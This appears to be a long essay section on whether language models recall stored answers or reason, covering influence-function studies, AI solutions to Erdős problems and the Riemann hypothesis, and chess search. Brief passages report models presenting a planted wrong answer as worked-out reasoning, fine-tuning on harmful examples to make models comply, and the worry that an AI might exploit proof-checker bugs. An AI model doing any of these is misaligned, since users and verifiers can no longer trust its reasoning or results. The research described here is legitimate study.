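Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to test whether models look up the answers to maths questions. They studied two models in Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, which are small and dated now. Ranking the whole training text for one question would have taken about as much computation as training the model, so they sampled 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

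Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 questions that needed reasoning. The researchers chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them right. The smaller model's reasoning questions were two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7 and the slope of a line through two points. The larger model had the same slope questions and some simple equations to solve for *x*. The researchers then searched the most influential documents for the answers.

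| Finding | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning answers found in the top 500 documents | 2 | 0 |
| Slope questions with the method in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues counted an answer as found even if its steps were in separate documents. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, a keyword search found answers to the steps in documents that were in the sample but outside the top 500. They think the larger model's factual score was lower because it was asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

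The documents that influenced answers to slope questions included a short JavaScript program that computes the equation of a line, and an exam question on the formula. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. The same pattern was weaker for sums and equations, and it didn't appear for most factual questions, where each answer depended on its own set of documents. To check whether the pattern arose only because the questions looked alike, the researchers repeated the experiment with similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning, and the pattern mostly disappeared. Single documents also usually had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones.

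Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures learned from many documents, which is unlike retrieval. They acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on rare documents that the sample missed, but think this unlikely for such simple maths because the documents they found were so relevant. The experiment covered only simple arithmetic, slopes and equations, and left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

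### Recall and reasoning in the same answer

A reasoning model can have a memorised answer and a worked solution for the same question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, tested which one decides the final answer. They gave models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters multiple-choice questions that each model could already answer correctly. In some trials they added a misleading hint to the model's written reasoning, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'". In others they planted a false memory by training the model to give a particular wrong answer. They also combined the two.

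Both interventions changed some answers in every setting, and changed more when the two pointed to the same wrong answer. When they pointed to different wrong answers, the model sometimes followed the hint and sometimes the planted memory. Wang and colleagues conclude that recall and reasoning operate at the same time. Planted memories had the least effect in maths and logic, in larger models, and in models trained by rewarding right answers. They had more effect in models trained to imitate the written work of another model, DeepSeek-R1. Those models often wrote out reasoning that led to the planted answer, and gave that answer as if they had worked it out.

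The experiment shows that a stored answer can override reasoning, but not how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers deliberately trained in each false answer. The hints are harder to interpret, because a model that accepts an expert's opinion may be deferring to it rather than reasoning. Still, the results agree with Ruis and colleagues' finding that models depend less on stored answers in maths than in other subjects.

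### How reliable is the tracing?

Much of this evidence depends on influence functions, which have failed some direct tests. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, then tried to trace the models' harmful answers to the harmful examples. Influence functions ranked a harmful example first at most 7.3% of the time for Llama 2, no better than the 8% expected by chance, and at most 21.2% of the time for Mistral. Comparing the models' internal representations of the texts ranked a harmful example first at least 96% of the time.

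One of their explanations is that the approximations lose most of the information in *H*. Another is that the size of a change in the parameters is a poor guide to behaviour. Training on harmful examples moved Llama 2's parameters as far as training on harmless ones, but only the harmful examples made it comply with most harmful requests. This is a serious problem for influence functions, but the test used small sets of extra training data and different approximations from EK-FAC. When Ruis and colleagues removed the documents that EK-FAC identified as influential from a model's extra training data and retrained it, accuracy fell much more than when they removed documents at random.

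A later test did not support the preference for internal representations. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. Comparing internal representations found few of these documents. EK-FAC found 70% of them when one document taught each fact, but 45% when 50 documents did. Ordinary word matching did better than most influence-based methods, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

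Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in a document usually lies in a few tokens. The standard method averages these with all the rest, and it multiplies each token's slopes by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact well enough to give the right word a probability of 0.99, that word's slopes shrink to a hundredth of their size. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

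In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences relevant to a fact or grammatical construction, then checked whether influence functions identified those sentences. Relevant sentences made up as much as 86% of the ten ranked most influential for one grammatical construction, but only 30% for another and at most 35% for facts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the ten sentences ranked most influential for a fact named only one of the two things in it, such as Paris but not France, and 19% named both.

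Those other sentences may not all be errors. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its training text covered well. When the researchers retrained it without the sentences that named both things, and without many that named only one, it still got about 400 of those facts right. The test was multiple choice, so a model could sometimes pick the right answer from related facts, as a person might guess an Italian birthplace from an Italian name.

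The best evidence for influence functions comes from retraining. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "themselves" and "herself". For each one, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern and trained the model again. For every pattern, accuracy fell further than after removing similar sentences at random, by a median of about 12 percentage points. So influence functions had found sentences that helped teach a pattern without being examples of it.

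Results also depend on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 tracing methods and found that those based on gradients, internal representations and shared words agreed little with one another. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, add that finding an influential document does not establish why it was influential. Its subject, wording or layout could each produce the same score.

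These tests weaken Ruis and colleagues' evidence from sums more than their evidence from slope questions. The researchers rarely found the answers to sums among the most influential documents, but a result such as 7 − 4 = 3 must occur in a great many documents, and EK-FAC found fewer of the right documents in such cases. The models could have memorised these results without any single document standing out. The slope documents showed the method, turned up for nearly every slope question, and influenced questions with different numbers in similar ways. Together with the retraining results for grammar, this is fair evidence that models learn procedures and general patterns from texts that don't contain the answer, at least in school maths and grammar.

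Recalling a fact is closer to retrieval because it depends more on particular documents, which often state the answer. But most of the influential sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues found did not state the fact, and their model did not need many of those that did. Farrell and Shalizi wrote that researchers with access to the training text could trace a model's output to particular authors. This is realistic for a distinctive phrase, which OLMoTrace can find in seconds, but much less so for a fact that thousands of people have written down.

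## Can a language model find something nobody had written down?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are open. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and the site listed them as open only because Bloom hadn't known about those papers. Weil deleted the post.

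Olson (2025) wrote in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had simply taken answers from the internet and repeated them as its own. The answers did come from the internet, but Olson overlooks that the people who cared most about these problems had missed them.

### Finding lost solutions

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney put one of the Erdős problems into ChatGPT and got back a reference to a solution. Scientific American reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another eleven. Within months, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through this kind of literature search.

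An ordinary search engine is poor at this task because the papers often don't mention Erdős and may state the result in other terms, so a system has to recognise that two differently worded statements mean the same thing. Google's Gemini found an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper that settled problem 1089, apparently without the paper's author noticing. In an explanation quoted by Marcus, Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher whose own posts had added to the confusion, later said the excitement was about tools that help researchers navigate and connect existing knowledge, not about AI discovering results on its own.

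So in October 2025, the best-known mathematical success of a language model fitted the description of it as a search engine. One mathematician still objected to the phrase "just a search engine", because a model had once or twice pointed out a result that unblocked a proof. In those cases, the mathematician made the new proof using a result the model had retrieved.

### From lost solutions to new ones

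Not all of the 100 were literature searches. Another passage from the same article, quoted by Human Progress, says that in many cases language models pieced together existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human help.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA who tracks AI work on the list, dates the first solution that an AI found on its own to 4 January 2026. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 281. Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. Earlier proofs may have influenced the model, but Tao found its proof "rather different" from them, according to The Decoder. He also warned against reading too much into such successes. The problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and many of the easier ones had stood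 for fifty years because nobody had seriously tried them. In a database of attempts, the success rate was 1% to 2%. The Decoder also reports Tao's caution that, more than once, a problem an AI had "solved" turned out to have a published solution already.

AI models solved two harder problems in May 2026. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Liam Price, an American amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem about a generalisation of prime numbers, and the model solved it. The second problem dates from 1946, when Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems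 Are Falling to AI* calls the problem simple to explain and mathematically deep.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, turned the list into a formal test of models' mathematical ability. At that time, the list had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. The other 565 include every problem that people solved, before or after AI, as well as those with lost solutions and those with new AI proofs.

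### Propose and check

A system can also find new things with a fairly weak language model if something else tests the model's guesses. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that was the first well-known example in mathematics.

One of their problems, the cap set problem, is a bigger version of the card game Set. A point is a list of eight numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The aim is to collect as many points as possible with no three that add up to zero in every position, where counting wraps round so that 1 + 2 = 0. With lists of only two numbers there are nine points, and the largest possible collection has four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (0,2) would break the rule, because (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) add up to (0,0).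 With eight numbers, the largest collection anyone had found held 496 points.

FunSearch did not ask the language model for a collection. It asked for a short program that gives each point a priority. A fixed program then went through the points from the highest priority to the lowest and added each one that didn't complete a forbidden three. The first priority program gave every point a zero. From there the system repeated these steps:

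1. It took two earlier programs with good scores from a database and put them in the prompt, the worse one first, labelled as successive versions.
2. The language model wrote the next version.
3. An ordinary program ran the new version, built the collection and counted its points. It threw out versions that crashed or took too long.
4. The new version went into the database with its score, where it could become an example in a later prompt.

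The database kept separate populations of programs. From time to time, FunSearch deleted the worse half of the populations and restarted them from the best programs in the others, so that the search didn't settle too early on one idea. After about a million programs, it had a collection of 512 points, though only 4 of 140 runs got that far. The result is easy to check because any two points have exactly one third point that would complete a forbidden three. A computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is missing from the collection each time.

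Fetching two good programs from the database is retrieval, like a web search, and the model learned Python from its training text. But the loop as a whole searches over possible programs, and that search produced the record. When it began, the database did not contain a collection of 512 points, and as far as anyone knows, neither did the training text. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regarded the model mainly as a source of varied programs that run and occasionally contain an interesting idea.

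AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor from May 2025, uses stronger Gemini models and edits whole programs of hundreds of lines instead of one short function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the larger tables. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, which anyone can confirm by multiplying out the algebra.

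Both systems need a score that can rise gradually, so that a collection of 500 points counts as progress towards 512. An unfinished proof has no such score. But if a proof consists of many small results, a proof-checking program can test each one separately, so the model gets feedback before the whole proof is finished.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero only at points with a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a well-understood set. This would limit how unevenly the primes can be spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the conjecture implies that a standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

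On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a related problem in number systems with finitely many elements. Stepanov counted points by constructing a function with a many-times-repeated zero at each one. A function of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there are at most 100 points. Ordinary whole numbers lack a good equivalent of a repeated zero, because finding one requires a derivative, and whole numbers don't have derivatives in the usual sense.

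Alpöge chose the setting by analogy with a simpler problem where two ideas had worked together. Claude then proposed using a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another, to get the effect of repeated zeros. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain would have √*X* links, or a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" its human partner near the end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the announcement at length. Its timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result on what the announcement calls the Stepanov determinant, to 16 November.

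The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's users verified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) set out four checks in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

- The statement is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where number theorists had already examined it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people did this and got the same file.
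- The code proves that statement and not some easier one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) lists 175,187 modules, and the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker verified the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, which Joachim Breitner had only just written, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people had begun to wonder whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem.

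### Computer science and elliptic curves

Two more results came from unreleased Anthropic models. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system running one of these models, on the third day of a run. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about a body of data, on most random inputs, with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Lean has certified the proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through it and understood it.

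The other result concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method does substantially better, and had used that assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths. For a million numbers, that would cut the work for 3SUM by only about 1%, leaving aside constant factors, so the importance is theoretical. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified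 and strengthened it. To do that they had to understand it, which is a different kind of check from Lean's.

In the argument about retrieval, 3SUM may be the clearest case. Where the model's training text discussed the question, it would mostly have treated the faster method as impossible. A system that continued a prompt with what people usually write next would have repeated that assumption.

The recent records for elliptic curves look more like FunSearch. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank measures how rich its supply of solutions in fractions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. According to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), in Quanta Magazine, the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Elkies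 built families of curves that all have high rank, then searched them for curves of even higher rank. The new curves are discoveries, since nobody had found them before, but the method was already in the literature. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding more examples one at a time can't show that they do.

### Do the proofs only recombine what was known?

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that only the arrangement of the proofs is new, and some evidence supports this view. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on equations for the flow of fluids, credits the basic idea of that work to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and says that no language model proposed it. Claude reached a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function while trying unsuccessfully to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and in August 2026 Anthropic described that result as extending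 the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

In one case, people dispute where the idea came from. OpenAI proved in September 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied the allegations.

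In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the proof draws on earlier mathematics. He sorted the parts of five Lean proofs into 35 fields by the names of their files and theorems. Three of the proofs came from people, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof was spread over the most fields, an effective number of 12, and had the highest share of links between steps that joined two different fields, at 29%. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that a program did the sorting automatically and sorted two of the other proofs more roughly. He adds that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the Riemann proof.

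People's proofs also build on earlier theorems, and mathematicians don't call them unoriginal for that reason. Earlier in 2026 Tao had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas, and a new connection is a recombination of existing ideas. The hard part is choosing the right combination. If a mathematician knew only 1,000 techniques and a proof needed a sequence of ten, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences. Every number theorist had access to the pieces of the Riemann proof, yet a week before the announcement forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035.

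Mathematicians who have studied AI proofs closely give mixed accounts of how new the ideas are. Tao said the proof of problem 281 differed from earlier ones, which is a much weaker claim than saying its ideas were new. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) concerns a weaker statement than Riemann's, that the zeros keep a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts have worked through that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". For the full Riemann hypothesis, the main claim of new ideas comes from Alpöge, who describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's but calls one of the ideas that led to it "new and shocking". Alpöge knows the proof better than anyone, but also works for the company that made Claude.

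Nobody else can yet say much about the proof, because nobody has read it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version in ordinary mathematical prose passed 250,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". It also quotes Tao's hope that mathematicians will put more effort into digesting proofs and finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". If someone finds a short core in the 17 million lines, it will be much easier to judge whether that core is new. Tao's blog post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks the November results by how far people have digested them. The top-ranked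 result is a proof about another set of fluid equations. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote it out for human readers with heavy help from AI.

### What stored answers can't explain

A language model has no stored answer to retrieve for the Riemann hypothesis or 3SUM. The solution to a minor Erdős problem may be in a forgotten paper, as the October 2025 episode showed, but a forgotten proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to imagine, given how many people have looked for one since 1859.

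The results also meet Kambhampati's standard for doing more than retrieval, which is that a system must be able to establish from first principles that its guess is right. A Lean proof does that. Kambhampati could answer that Lean, not the model, established that the proof was right, and that he had always recommended pairing a model with a checker. That answer is fair for FunSearch, where the model only wrote short programs and couldn't determine which were good. It is weaker for the Riemann proof, because Lean can reject bad steps and fill in some routine ones, but it doesn't choose the theta lifts.

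Selection is a more serious worry. If developers try a thousand problems and announce the ten they solve, readers learn little about the typical attempt, and in early 2026 attempts on Erdős problems nearly always failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis because it was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That is a good reply for the most capable models, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot works something out instead of recalling it. The same system may well do both within one answer.

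It is also unclear how much the result depended on Alpöge, who had planned since student days to work on the problem and picked the setting in which Claude's suggestions turned out to be useful. A less knowledgeable user might not have reached the result, though Price needed no special knowledge to get the proof about generalised primes.

Zador likens the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov. Every theorem already follows from the axioms, so a proof is a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the hard part is searching the tree. Trying every path would be hopeless. With only ten choices at each step, a proof of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ possible paths, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the Riemann proof has far more than 100 steps. Claude must have ignored almost all of the tree. Still, the comparison gives critics another sense of "search"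 to object to. If they can no longer say that the machine looked up a stored answer, they can say that it merely searched through the possibilities, as critics said of chess computers.

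## Why were chess computers dismissed as mere search?

Long before a computer could play chess well, scientists regarded the game as a test of whether a machine could think. When a computer beat the world champion, many people decided that chess had never required thought. They usually pointed out that the computer examined about 200 million positions a second, while a person examines two or three.

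### Chess as a test of thought

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon chose the game partly because its rules and goal are exact, and partly because most people believed that playing it well took thinking. A program that played well would therefore force people either to accept that a machine can think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written a chess program, went further and said that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

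John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, compared chess to the fruit fly, the fast-breeding insect from which geneticists learned much of what they know about heredity. McCarthy (1997), *AI as Sport*, a book review for *Science*, credits the comparison to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who made it in 1965. Researchers hoped to learn about thinking in general by studying a simple game.

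Shannon showed that no machine could play perfectly by following every line to the end. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A practical program has to stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead with an evaluation function. In Shannon's example, a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each weak pawn subtracts half a point, and each available move adds a tenth. If White is a knight ahead but has one more weak pawn than Black and ten fewer available moves, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 in White's favour.

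### Looking ahead and cutting branches

The program combines these scores using a method called minimax. Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores all nine resulting positions. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest score that can follow it. In Shannon's example the lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6. The other scores in this table are made up to complete the tree.

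| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +4 | +1 |
| B | −7, +5, +2 | −7 |
| C | −2, −6, 0 | −6 |

White should play A, because B leads to +5 only if Black blunders. To look further ahead, the program repeats this process, taking the highest score on White's moves and the lowest on Black's.

The program can choose the right move, A, after scoring only five of the nine positions. Scoring the three replies to A shows that A guarantees White at least +1. The first reply to B scores −7. Black could choose that reply, so B is worth −7 at most, and the program skips the other two. The first reply to C scores −2, which is also below +1, so the program skips the rest of that branch too. C is actually worth −6, but the program doesn't need the exact value to reject it.

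This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two limits the program keeps, which are the best scores that White and Black can each already be sure of. Several people invented it independently, among them McCarthy and the team of Newell and Simon, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. It saves far more in a deeper search. If each side makes three moves and has 30 to choose from at every turn, there are 729 million final positions, but a program that always examines the strongest moves first needs to score only about 54,000. If the program in the example had started with C, it would have scored seven positions instead of five.

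Alpha-beta pruning never changes the result of a search. Forward pruning is riskier because it drops moves that merely look bad, and a strong sacrifice looks bad at first.

Shannon distinguished two kinds of chess program. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. He expected it to be slow, and also weak because it would stop even halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side briefly seems to be a queen ahead. A type B program follows checks and captures until the position is quiet, and ignores lines that seem pointless. People play more like type B. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and one considered just 44 positions before choosing a move. But Shannon thought that even type B relied too much on "brute force". He compared it to a beginner who has enormous energy for calculation and no experience.

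According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, programmers preferred selective (type B) search until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms put brute-force (type A) search ahead. At the 1980 world championship for programs, Belle, which had special hardware for deep search, convincingly won a playoff against Chaos, one of the last programs to search selectively. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, considered this perhaps the best evidence that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge, and added that AI researchers were still reluctant to accept this conclusion. Schaeffer (2001) recalls that programs that imitated human thinking generally played poorly, and that a little chess knowledge combined with deep search worked better.

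McCarthy thought that chess programmers had achieved this success by abandoning what made the game worth studying. People think about parts of the board separately for a while, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and they reject a move because it resembles one that has just failed. Programs did neither, and spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. He said it was as if geneticists had spent the century breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have given them some science and very fast flies. His complaint was about what researchers learned from the machines, but many critics in 1997 confused this with the separate question of whether the machines were intelligent.

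### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of a project that Feng-hsiung Hsu began as a student at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989. That year their computer, then called Deep Thought, lost a two-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It played him again as Deep Blue in February 1996, winning the first game but losing the six-game match 4–2. In May 1997 it won a rematch 3½–2½.

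The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed for chess. It usually looked six to eight moves ahead, and twenty or more along some lines. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 parts, many of them for special kinds of position, and its designers set some of the values by analysing thousands of master games. Its opening moves came from a book of about 4,000 positions prepared by grandmasters and a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. Its endgame database covered every position with five or fewer pieces. So Deep Blue retrieved its first moves and some of its last ones, and searched for the moves in between.

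IBM doubled Deep Blue's speed between the 1996 and 1997 matches, but this can't explain much of its improvement. Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata calculated the effect in their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). After alpha-beta pruning and similar methods, looking ahead by one more move by one side multiplied the machine's work by only four or five, so doubling its speed let it see at most half of one player's move further. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters watching thought it played quite differently. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the gain came from chess knowledge, especially the ability to weigh the same feature differently in different kinds of position. The team had spent part of the fifteen months between the matches putting Deep Blue through what *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters*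 (1997) calls "chess school".

Retrieval also helped decide the match. The score was level before the last game. In that game, Kasparov played two familiar opening moves in the wrong order. Deep Blue had the right reply in its opening book, and Kasparov resigned twelve moves later.

### The dismissals

The bluntest dismissal came from IBM. In the frequently asked questions on its website for the match, IBM answered "no" to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. It wrote that the machine was less "intelligent" than the stupidest person, and that it reacted instead of thinking. McCarty (1997), in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, copied the text from IBM's site to an academic mailing list the day before the final game, and it is often quoted as if a critic had written it.

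IBM had commercial reasons to play down Deep Blue. Van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, suggests that the company did not want the public to see it as a Dr Frankenstein. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, blames the bad reputation that artificial intelligence had gained from unkept promises, including repeated forecasts of a chess champion within ten years. Korf also found that IBM's denial that Deep Blue used AI depended on equating AI with the imitation of human thought. The usual definition covers any technique for solving problems like chess, and by that definition search with an evaluation function is one of the clearest cases of AI.

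Other well-known dismissals date from Kasparov's win over Deep Blue in February 1996. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report from that month, now on The Spokesman-Review's site, quotes Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had described chess as a creative activity in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings.

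The philosopher John Searle, known for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about following rules without understanding, called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk". He argued that chess is mathematically trivial because every position has a best move. But the existence of a best move doesn't help anyone find it. By the same reasoning, mathematics would be trivial, since a computer that listed every possible proof would eventually reach a proof of any theorem that has one. Searle also said that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move. That objection would apply equally to an unconscious machine that chose its moves by insight instead of search.

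The columnist Charles Krauthammer's essay *Be Afraid* (1997) argues against dismissing Deep Blue, though he is sometimes counted among those who did because the essay says that computers "simply calculate". In the second game of the rematch, Kasparov steered towards a blocked position with little to calculate, where people usually outplay machines, but Deep Blue slowly squeezed him and won. Grandmasters said they would have taken the winner for a great human player. Krauthammer concluded that Deep Blue had passed a Turing test limited to chess, since observers couldn't tell its play from a person's, and that calculation on a large enough scale had turned into something like intuition.

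That impression may be a poor guide. On the 44th move of the first game, a bug made Deep Blue pick a legal move at random. Kasparov didn't know this and took the strange move as a sign of superior intelligence.

Hubert Dreyfus had doubted chess programs thirty years earlier in Dreyfus (1965), *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation. His argument there was more careful than the claim people often attribute to him, that a computer could never play good chess. He argued that programs lacked three things people rely on: awareness of what lies at the edge of attention, the ability to tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerance of ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and thought programmers could handle two. Chess fell into a third, where he expected rules of thumb to run into difficulty sooner or later, though he called it an empirical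 question how far they could go. He thought major progress there would require a different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only example.

Deep Blue was an ordinary kind of computer, only much faster, so its win counts against Dreyfus's forecast. It counts less against his other conclusion, which Brey (2001) summarises as saying that programs had solved particular problems without giving any insight into intelligence itself. McCarthy, who usually disagreed with Dreyfus, said something similar about tournament chess in 1997.

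### Unintelligent steps

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, agreed with the critics that Deep Blue was not really intelligent but thought they had given a bad reason. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the long version of a New York Times article, he argued that Deep Blue fell short because it was too narrow. It could win a game of chess but couldn't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. McDermott thought intelligence was above all the ability to respond creatively to many kinds of situation.

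Critics objected that Deep Blue searched "blindly", without understanding the position. McDermott replied that any explanation of intelligence has to break it down into parts that are not themselves intelligent, because an intelligent part would still need explaining. A brain presumably works through billions of neurons carrying out tiny operations, none of them clever. So if anyone ever builds an intelligent computer, its individual steps will look as blind as Deep Blue's.

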